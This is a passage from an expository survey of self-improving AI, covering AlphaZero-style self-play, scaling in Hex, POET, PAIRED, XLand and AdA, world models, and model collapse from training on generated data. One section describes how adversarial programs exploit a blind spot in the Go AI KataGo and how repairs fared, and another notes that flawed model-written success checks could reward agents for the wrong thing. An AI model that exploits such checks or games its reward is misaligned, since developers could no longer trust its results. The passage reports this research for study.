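At the end of the run, search added 2,130 points, the difference between the first row and the last. After 29 million games, the network still had a lot to learn from its own search, though a network of fixed size may be unable to store everything a search can work out.

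The researchers also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. Imitating people therefore seems to have been a handicap in the long run. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard human corner sequences and later favored previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn "ladders", long zigzag chases that human beginners learn early.

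AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it played 44 million chess games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. It then won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a leading chess program. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program that was both general and strong.

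"General" here describes the method. DeepMind used it to train a separate network for each game, and the chess network learned nothing about Go from playing millions of games of chess.

### What comes from outside

No person intervened while AlphaGo Zero trained, so the loop was closed in the strict sense. It still depended heavily on knowledge that people had built in:

- **Exact rules.** The search can try a move, see precisely what follows, and take it back, thousands of times before each real move.
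- **A perfect verifier that costs almost nothing.** The rules determine the winner of every finished game without error. In the three-day run they did so about 19 times a second.

The designers also matched the network to the board's grid, built in the assumption that a rotated Go position is equivalent to the original, and tuned the search settings. These choices probably matter less, since AlphaZero dropped the symmetry assumption and used almost the same settings for all three games.

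In a two-player game, self-play also provides an opponent of equal strength. A program that plays its own copy wins about half the time at every stage, so the difficulty rises as fast as the program improves. This automatically produces the kind of progression from easier to harder tasks that Avida's experimenters had to arrange by hand.

### The ceiling

A finite game has a best possible way to play, which limits how much training can improve a player. In Go and chess, nobody knows how far programs are from perfect play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied a game small enough to measure that distance.

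The game is Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and rated the snapshots by playing them against one another. A rating of zero corresponds to MoHex's perfect play.

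In each training run, performance followed an S-shaped curve, staying near random play at first, then climbing and levelling off. The best networks levelled off at a score of zero, which means they matched MoHex. On a 9 × 9 board, reaching that level took a little under three hours on one consumer graphics card, and more self-play could not improve the networks further.

During the climb, each tenfold increase in computing added about 500 Elo points, and a program with twice its opponent's computing won about two thirds of the games. Jones points out that the player with twice the computing also wins two thirds of the time in a very simple game, where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing and the highest number wins. Perhaps training at Hex amounts to collecting strategies and playing the best one found, though Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence. *AlphaZero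 Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar growth with computing in Connect Four and Pentago.

In the fitted curves, adding one row and column to the board lowers performance by about 430 points at a given amount of computing, and a tenfold increase in computing raises it by about 510. Perfect play on the next board size therefore takes 10^(430/510), or about seven, times as much computing. Perfect play on a 9 × 9 board takes roughly 118,000 times as much as on a 3 × 3 board.

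If the trend continued to 19 × 19, perfect play would need about 280 million times as much computing as on 9 × 9. That would take nearly 100,000 years on Jones's graphics card, or about a year on 100,000 of them. This is only a rough estimate, because Jones tested nothing above 9 × 9. But within the range tested, curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones well.

Lenski and colleagues could not tell whether their bacteria's rising fitness had an upper limit. Playing strength in Hex certainly has one, but on a large board a program could improve steadily throughout a training run without showing any sign of that limit.

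### Going in circles

Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, and so does simple self-play. A program that mostly plays rock learns to play paper by playing against its copy. The next version learns scissors and the one after that returns to rock, so each version beats the one before it without being any better overall than the first.

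In AlphaGo Zero, a new network took over generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one. This test would not detect versions beating each other in a cycle, because in rock-paper-scissors each new version could easily beat the last without improving overall. AlphaGo Zero nevertheless improved smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier research had led people to expect. Training on the latest 500,000 games may have helped, since they covered about 20 rounds of play and so included data from several past versions.

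DeepMind's AlphaStar, a 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, faced the problem more directly. StarCraft players build armies while seeing little of what their opponent is building, and most armies lose to some other army. DeepMind replaced the single opponent with a league that included frozen copies of past versions. A new version that had forgotten how to beat an old strategy would lose to these copies and have to relearn. Other members of the league, called exploiters, trained mainly to find weaknesses in the main agents, whether or not they could beat anyone else.

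Training an agent against a league takes much more computing than training it against one copy of itself. AlphaStar also began by imitating human games, which gave it a range of strategies to start from, so its success doesn't show that a league can generate enough variety without human games.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found an exception to some researchers' argument that real games become less like rock-paper-scissors as players get stronger. They targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

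Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and during its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first version won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The researchers then blocked this tactic and trained the adversary again.

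The next adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Even with ten million simulations per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The adversary is a poor Go player that ordinary amateurs beat, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. It wins by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones around some of the adversary's own, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

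A person can exploit this weakness without long practice against a frozen copy of the program, the kind of practice that might expose weaknesses in any fixed player. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

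Self-play is a plausible cause of the network's weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that fights between large groups take a vast number of forms. Ordinary ones occur often enough in self-play for the network to learn them reasonably well, but ring-shaped groups are rare, and what the network learns about other groups doesn't transfer well enough to them. Playing a copy of itself gives the program an opponent of the right difficulty, but the copy has the same habits, so both can avoid the same part of the game indefinitely.

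KataGo's developer started some self-play games from hand-written positions that contained such rings, beginning in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but a retrained one recovered. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair further and tried two more. For each, they trained new adversaries against the repaired program:

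| Repair | Simulations per move by the repaired program | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |

Over the nine rounds, an adversary searched for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against each one. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing won 81% of its games against it, as the table shows. Nearly all the successful attacks used some form of the ring, with differences a human would find trivial. The exception led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating positions mattered.

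The remaining repair was to change the kind of network. KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points on the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program played at just below superhuman level but the same attack still beat it. This apparently rules out the network's design as the cause of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause.

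*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with a network that alternates the two designs. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the network cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But both networks compared had learned from human games, so the result is weak evidence about self-play. The test also used an existing attack, and the earlier repairs had resisted existing attacks too, until someone trained a new adversary.

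So far, repairs have made KataGo harder to exploit but haven't removed the weakness. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make an attack too hard to find, and the falling success rates at high search give this some support. KataGo still got stronger against ordinary opponents, which means a rising rating can hide a serious weakness. People found this one by training a program with a different goal.

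### From board games to the world

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would work on other structured problems, such as protein folding or the search for new materials. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued much more broadly that AI systems were nearing the limit of what they could learn from human data, and that imitation alone would not take them far beyond human knowledge. They said the next systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions over long periods, as AlphaZero learned from the results of its games. They expected this data to keep improving, because a more capable agent has more instructive experiences.

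Silver and Sutton proposed basing rewards on measurements from the world instead of human opinions about whether an action looks good. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a teaching assistant from exam results. People would still choose which measurements matter and could change that choice if they disliked the outcome.

Results are harder to check outside games. AlphaGo Zero could finish 19 games in a second, but it may take months to see whether a health assistant's advice worked, and even then no one will know what would have happened without it. A measurement can also improve while the thing people care about gets worse, as when a teacher drills pupils on the exam and neglects the subject. This problem doesn't arise in Go because the result being measured, winning the game, is also the goal.

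The search is hard to transfer as well. AlphaZero can take back a simulated move because it has the exact rules, while an agent in the world needs a model of what its actions will do, and that model will contain errors. The objection is much stronger for medicine or politics than for tasks such as software and mathematics. It is weakest there because computers can check much of the work with little computation, and self-play for theorem proving uses these checks.

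The proposal is also not a closed loop, because heart rates and exam results are external input. Silver and Sutton took AlphaZero as evidence that a system can learn without human examples. Their argument does not depend on the stronger claim that a system can learn without any input from the outside world.

Both have since started companies to pursue the idea. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, and investors have valued it at $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). It has chosen Google's cloud service to build what it calls "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). Money and computing on this scale show that investors take the approach seriously, but they are weak evidence that it will work.

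Sutton left the AI company Keen in July 2026 to build a system that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces the new company, Oak Lab, and the reasoning behind it. Sutton and Javed, his former student and co-founder, call synthetic data "a big mistake". They think the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant correction from experience.

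## POET and XLand: programs that generate their own training tasks

Self-play gives a program increasingly strong opponents, but the game stays the same. A program that also invented its own tasks might avoid that limit. One of the first serious attempts, POET, came from a team at Uber that included Kenneth Stanley, who had helped build the artificial world Chromaria.

### How POET works

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) trained simulated two-legged walkers to cross obstacle courses. A small neural network controls each walker's hips and knees. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or using a lot of force, and loses 100 for falling. To solve a course, it must reach the far end with at least 230 points.

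A short list of numbers describes each course: the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, and builds up a collection in which every course has its own walker. It repeats these operations:

1. Once a walker scores 200 on its course, POET can copy the course and change some of the numbers at random. It discards copies on which the walker scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). From the rest it favours those least like the courses it has already seen. When the collection is full, the oldest courses drop out.
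2. Each walker trains on its own course. At every step, POET tries 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the versions that scored well.
3. At regular intervals, POET tries each walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

One of the first walkers learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. POET then added small stumps to a copy of the course, where a copy of the walker kept stumbling. After several hundred rounds, the copy had learned to stand up and jump, and POET moved it back to the flat course. With more training there, it reached a score of 349. When the researchers trained the crouching walker on flat ground for 3,000 rounds without any transfer, it never stood up and reached only 309.

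### Courses that direct training could not solve

The Uber team took five courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each one, using the same training method. The best score in 25 attempts was 39.6. These walkers usually learned to stop in front of a difficult obstacle, because they lose 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still.

The researchers also tried a conventional curriculum, which started on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards the target course, with as much computing as POET had used to reach that course. The curriculum often solved targets in the easiest of three difficulty classes, but it fell short in the other two. When the researchers ran POET itself without transfer, it solved no courses in the hardest class. Learning to solve a hard course apparently often involves training on other courses that nobody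 would have chosen as preparation for it.

The comparison favours POET somewhat, because the researchers picked the targets from courses that POET had already solved. POET might never reach a hard course chosen in advance, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee it will. But POET went a step beyond Avida by producing its own easier tasks, which people had to supply in Avida to make EQU possible.

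### Does the range of possible courses set the ceiling?

POET's short list of numbers can describe only a few kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a small neural network that computes the height of the ground at each horizontal position. The ground begins flat or sloping and can become more intricate as mutations add parts to the network.

The enhanced version of POET could no longer recognise a new course by comparing stump heights and gap widths, so it compares how the walkers rank on each course instead. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and may come last on flat ground but first among tall stumps. A course that ranks the walkers in an unfamiliar order probably poses a new kind of challenge. The team also made the rule for transfers stricter. About half of the original POET's replacement attempts had succeeded,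 many probably by luck, and the stricter rule cut this to 22%.

The researchers measured progress by keeping a running count of new courses created and solved. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when judged against all the walkers produced so far in the run, and if some walker later solves it. The first condition excludes courses that only repeat old challenges, and the second excludes impossible ones.

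The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. The enhanced version's count was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 rounds, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to learn.

This is probably the best test of whether the range of possible tasks sets the ceiling, but it isn't a clean one, because the enhanced version differs in more than its terrain. The team did test the other two changes separately on the old kind of course. The new way of recognising novelty gave the same variety and difficulty as before, for 82% more computing. The stricter transfers also gave the same variety and difficulty, for about 80% of the original computing. Neither change made the old courses any richer, so the new terrain is the likeliest reason that the count kept rising. (These tests did not use the running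 count, so the evidence is indirect.)

Even with the new terrain, the researchers expect the count to flatten eventually, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only so many landscapes. They call the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded". That may be true, but it is hard to test without an environment with an unlimited supply of tasks.

The walker's network could also limit progress. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning* (Nasir, Beukman and colleagues, 2022) compared Enhanced POET's fixed-size networks with networks that could grow. A small fixed network solved far fewer courses than the standard one. The standard network's progress began to slow after about 13,000 rounds, while the best version with growing networks continued at a steady rate.

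Nasir and colleagues conclude that a network of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity, but the evidence is mixed. They had the resources for only two runs of each version, and the growing networks used a different training method and more computation. The best version also tended to have fewer nodes than the fixed networks it beat, which would be surprising if capacity were the limit. The researchers attribute part of its advantage to trying a wider range of actions, and that may be the better explanation.

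### Regret, and how it rules out impossible tasks

POET's filter relies on thresholds that people chose, and POET discards many of the courses it generates. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network to design the tasks. The simplest method is to reward the designer whenever the learner fails, but this can lead the designer to set impossible tasks, such as a maze whose goal is completely walled off.

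Their method, PAIRED, adds a second learner. The first is the protagonist, which the researchers actually want to train, and the second is the antagonist. Both attempt every task, and the designer's reward is the difference between their scores:

regret(*θ*) = *U*(antagonist, *θ*) − *U*(protagonist, *θ*)

Here *θ* describes the task, such as the position of every wall in a maze, and *U* is a learner's score on it. Training adjusts the designer and the antagonist to increase regret and the protagonist to reduce it.

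Suppose that reaching the goal of a maze earns 1 point minus a small penalty for every step, and that failing earns 0. The designer might have these options:

| Maze | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Regret | Designer's reward if paid for failure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Short maze | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Long maze | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

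A designer rewarded only for the protagonist's failure gets the same reward for any of the last three mazes, so nothing steers it away from the impossible one. If the reward is regret instead, the impossible maze earns nothing because the antagonist also fails it. The short maze earns the most because the antagonist finishes it quickly. Once the protagonist can solve the short maze just as quickly, its regret falls to 0 and the long maze becomes the best choice. The difficulty therefore rises without anyone setting a threshold.

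True regret compares a learner's performance with the best possible performance, which PAIRED approximates using the antagonist's performance. A maze that is solvable but too hard for the antagonist therefore also scores 0. And if the two learners become equally good at every maze the designer produces, the designer gets no guidance about what to try next. PAIRED can therefore stall even when many useful tasks remain.

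Dennis and colleagues tested the trained protagonists on mazes that people had designed. On the two most maze-like ones, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Learners whose designer was rewarded when they failed succeeded in 10% and 0%, and learners trained on randomly placed walls never succeeded. PAIRED's success rates are not high, but randomly placed walls very rarely form anything like a maze, so the designer had come to produce a kind of structure that nobody had specified.

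### XLand and AdA

DeepMind tried a much larger range of tasks in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), which introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional playground. Each task combines a world (the terrain and the objects in it), a game (a goal for each player) and the other players. The goals are built from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow pyramid. In hide-and-seek, for instance, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's goal is not to be seen. About 200 such relations can be combined into more than 10³⁷ different two-player games, not counting the different worlds they can be played in.

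The researchers found that training failed on a fixed mix of tasks but succeeded when the program kept adjusting the mix to the agents' current abilities. After about 700,000 games, the final agent could score in every test task that humans could solve, including a version of capture the flag that it had never played in training. Scoring is fairly easy, since an agent earns reward for every moment its goal is met, but the range of tasks was impressive.

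A second version of XLand, which allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, added rules for what happens when objects touch. A yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish on contact and leave a purple cube, and the agent often has to discover such rules by experiment. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent called AdA on this version. AdA gets several tries at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. It remembers earlier tries, but its parameters do not change. On 30 new tasks that people had written, it improved from one try to the next about as fast as human players did.

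AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion that the researchers had generated in advance. The training program kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret and trained AdA on those. This worked much better than choosing tasks at random.

The experiments also suggest that AdA was limited by the tasks it trained on. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for larger networks. Making the network larger helped less when the tasks were simple. People could also solve a test task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Bauer and colleagues note that situations like this are extremely rare in XLand.

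So a space of 10⁴⁰ tasks can still provide almost no practice in an ordinary skill. Most of those tasks rearrange the same few ingredients, so their number greatly exaggerates how much there is to learn. The enormous number of possible programs in Tierra and Avida was misleading in the same way, and evolution stalled in both systems.

### Why the novelty might run out

Hughes and colleagues, who defined open-endedness in terms of an observer, judge both AdA and POET to be open-ended for a limited time. They know these systems well, since four of the eight also worked on AdA and one of them, Michael Dennis, co-led the PAIRED paper.

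Someone watching AdA train would keep seeing unexpected new skills, but "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" estimates that the novelty starts to level off after about a month, because the range of tasks and the size of the network are limited. The paper argues that with ten times as much compute, AdA would "almost certainly" no longer be open-ended. It also predicts that POET will stop once its walkers can cross every terrain POET can produce.

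The argument about POET follows almost directly from how the program works, and the original version's flat curve supports it. The argument about AdA is more of an extrapolation. Bauer and colleagues report that improvement had slowed at every network size but that they had not trained until it stopped. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks show that a slowing curve need not have a ceiling. Still, the gains from more tasks and larger networks suggest that the number of tasks and the size of the network were both limiting AdA.

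Hughes and colleagues are stricter about language models trained on a fixed collection of data. They say these models are not open-ended for an observer who can learn that collection. They reason that the data must be learnable, since the model learned it, and that an observer who has learned it too will eventually find nothing new in the model's output. People may keep being surprised for much longer, but only because nobody can remember that much data.

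This seems right for a model that only imitates its data. It is less clearly right for a model that has also learned from its own scored attempts, because the scoring can favour answers that were rare or absent in the original text. They also allow that a model might combine old ideas in endlessly new ways if something outside it checked which combinations were valid.

### Language models as task designers

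Hughes and colleagues therefore propose combining the two approaches, with language models supplying the breadth that POET and XLand lack. OMNI (2023) and OMNI-EPIC (2024) are early attempts to do this.

Measures such as regret cannot distinguish a worthwhile task from a pointless variation. For example, an agent might be able to improve forever at placing a block a centimetre further to the left. OMNI therefore prompts a language model with a list of what the agent can already do, and has it pick other tasks that would be interesting to learn next. In OMNI-EPIC, the language model also writes the program for each new environment and the code that checks whether the agent has succeeded.

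A general programming language can describe anything a computer can simulate, so the main limit is now the language model, which will mostly propose tasks that resemble something in its training data. Checking whether an agent has succeeded also becomes less reliable. POET's simulator measures how far a walker has gone, whereas a mistake in a check written by a language model could reward an agent for the wrong thing.

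The sense of what is interesting also comes from people. Hughes and colleagues argue that language models can judge what is interesting because they have absorbed human ideas of it from vast amounts of human data. That is useful if the goal is to produce things people care about, but it means the loop starts with a large external input.

### Training inside generated worlds

Another way to widen the range of tasks is to replace the hand-written simulator with a model that generates the environment. Genie, a Google DeepMind model trained on video, generates a scene and updates it in response to a player's actions. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues suggested that such models, together with learned reward models, could provide far larger and more realistic collections of tasks than existing simulators.

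By 2025 agents were training in such worlds. Genie 3 could turn a written description into a world that a user could explore for a few minutes, and DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA 2 practised in worlds like these. DeepMind's language model Gemini set the agent's tasks and estimated how well it did. Another DeepMind system, Dreamer 4, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft by practising entirely inside its own video model of the game, which it built from recordings of people playing.

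Such a loop could in principle run without any new data, but it would still depend on human-made material. With SIMA 2, the world, the tasks and the scores all came from models that had learned from such material, so much of the novelty is a recombination of what people have already filmed or written. However, an agent that practises for long enough can also find a sequence of actions that nobody in the recordings tried, much as POET's walker learned to stand up.

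A world generated by a video model can teach an agent only the causes and effects that the model has captured. If the training videos don't show how some material behaves under pressure, the model may show it incorrectly, and the agent will learn the error. A video model covers far more of the world than POET's simulator, which covers a tiny part but applies its rules consistently. The video model is sometimes wrong, and its mistakes could build up if developers train the next video model on its footage.

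## Model collapse: training repeatedly on generated text and images

A model trained on another model's output learns that model's mistakes and adds some of its own. In model collapse, these errors build up over many generations of models until the output is repetitive or meaningless. The Nature paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known.

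### The experiment that named the problem

The researchers started with OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on the artificial text alone, had it write another dataset, and continued for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

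They tested each generation on real articles and measured its perplexity, a form of the loss. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on real articles had cut the perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text then raised it by 20 to 28 points, so the later models had lost much, but not all, of what the first one learned. When every generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the decline was minor.

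The generated text looks worse than the scores suggest. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled remarks about architecture. The fifth-generation model produced a long list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Later generations produced a larger share of passages to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, but they also produced some that it would almost never have generated. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

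Rare cases disappear first because a finite sample can easily miss them. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions some fact, and each generation learns from 1,000 documents. Even if the model reproduces every frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of the next 1,000 documents mentions the fact. If none does, the fact cannot return, because no later training data contains it. A fact in one document out of ten has practically no chance of disappearing in a single generation.

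The researchers probably made the collapse worse by generating text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, point out that methods like this over-represent common text even when the model is perfect.

### The simplest case: a bell curve

Collapse can occur even when the model has the right form and the training procedure makes no mistakes. For example, the real data might follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², a measure of spread. The first model is a bell curve fitted to *n* samples of the real data, and each later model is a bell curve fitted to *n* new samples drawn from the previous one.

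The maximum-likelihood fit is the curve that makes the samples most probable. It uses the samples' average *x̄* as its mean, and its variance is

*s*² = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *μ*)² − (*x̄* − *μ*)²

The first term on the right has an expected value of *σ*². The second has an expected value of *σ*²/*n*, because that is how much an average of *n* samples varies. The expected variance of the fitted curve is therefore (1 − 1/*n*)*σ*², slightly too small. The next generation repeats the error on a curve that is already too narrow, so after *t* generations

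E[*σ*ₜ²] = (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ *σ*₀²

With 100 samples, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

The standard correction is to divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which makes the variance estimate unbiased. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variety still disappears eventually. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and repeated multiplication by such factors tends to shrink it. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original variance. The logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/*n* per generation on average, so the variance drifts toward zero.

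With 100 samples per generation, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations, even with the unbiased estimate. The average over all runs is still 100% because a few runs have become far more spread out than the original data. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, the average is 37% and a typical run has only about 13% left. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance falls to zero with probability 1. The mean also shifts randomly, because each generation adds a new error to the previous one's.

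This kind of loss is very slow when samples are large. The expected variance takes about 0.7*n* generations to halve, or about 700,000 generations with a million samples. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, do a similar calculation for data with a fixed list of possible outcomes. The expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of variety. They conclude that with datasets as large as the web, people could train trillions of models before noticing the loss.

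That seems right for errors caused by sampling alone, but larger samples do not remove a consistent bias. If a generator produces typical outputs too often, so that each generation keeps only 90% of the previous one's variance, about 35% is left after ten generations. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues simulated a bell curve with this kind of bias, and its variance collapsed quickly even with 10,000 samples per generation.

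Images can deteriorate quickly too. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a series of image generators, each on the previous one's output, starting from 32,768 small photographs. The early generators produced new images, but within several rounds they could only copy images from their training sets. The generated images had gathered into many tight clusters, but their overall variance had stayed about the same, so it would have been a poor warning sign. Starting with more real photographs delayed the change.

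### Keeping the old data

In the experiments and calculations above, each generation's output mostly or entirely replaces the data before it. On the web, by contrast, old pages usually remain when new ones appear. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the results of replacing the old data and of adding the new data to it.

Researchers trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the models' loss on stories like the originals rose steadily. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the loss stayed level or fell slightly, though the fall may only reflect longer training on a larger dataset. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tests whether keeping a fixed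 original dataset prevents collapse, but gives little evidence about whether people must have written that dataset.

The mathematical version uses linear regression. A learner estimates the coefficients of a linear formula from noisy examples, uses its fitted formula to generate new noisy examples, and fits the formula again. If new examples replace old ones, each generation adds the same amount of expected error, and the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the old examples stay, the *i*-th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the training data. Its noise therefore moves the coefficients 1/*i* as far, which adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total is then

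1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = *π*²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first model, however long the process continues.

It matters that the original data remain, and not only that the dataset grows. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered replacing everything with a larger and larger set of new synthetic examples, which adds about 1/*i* instead of 1/*i*² in each generation. These sums have no upper limit:

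| Generation | Old data replaced | Old data replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

(The numbers are multiples of the first model's error.)

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the same bound to a large family of standard statistical models, but it does not hold everywhere. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a simple type of image generator on photographs of faces, the error kept rising even when they kept the old data, though much more slowly than without it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

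Even where the bound holds, it limits the damage but doesn't guarantee improvement. In the regression model, the first generation, trained only on real data, is the best the loop ever produces, even if the loop never collapses.

### Why the two sides disagree

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing real and synthetic data does not solve the problem. They also study linear regression, but assume that a fixed share *p* of the training data follows a slightly wrong formula. As the dataset grows, the noise averages out and the learner settles on a compromise between the true formula and the wrong one. Its coefficients are off by *p* times the difference between the two, so the squared error can never fall below

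*p*² × (the error from training on the synthetic data alone)

More data cannot lower this error floor unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Even a 1% share creates a floor, but it is only one ten-thousandth of the error from purely synthetic training. At a one-third share, it is one ninth. A small share of synthetic data therefore matters mainly when a model is already so accurate that tiny errors count, or when the synthetic data are very bad.

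The two results don't contradict each other, because they depend on different assumptions:

- **Whether errors average out.** Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that each generation adds fresh random noise, which largely cancels over time. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a consistent error, which doesn't.
- **What counts as collapse.** For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a model collapses if its error keeps growing without limit. For Dohmatob and colleagues, it collapses if more data stop helping. The same model could pass one test and fail the other.
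- **How small changes affect the model.** Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, show that keeping old data works under certain smoothness conditions. Without them, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly, although their examples of this are artificial.
- **How training uses the two kinds of data.** *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) confirms that training on a mixture creates an error floor, but finds that a simple two-stage procedure avoids it.

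Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, found eight different definitions of collapse in 28 publications. One image generator's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that the generator had not collapsed.

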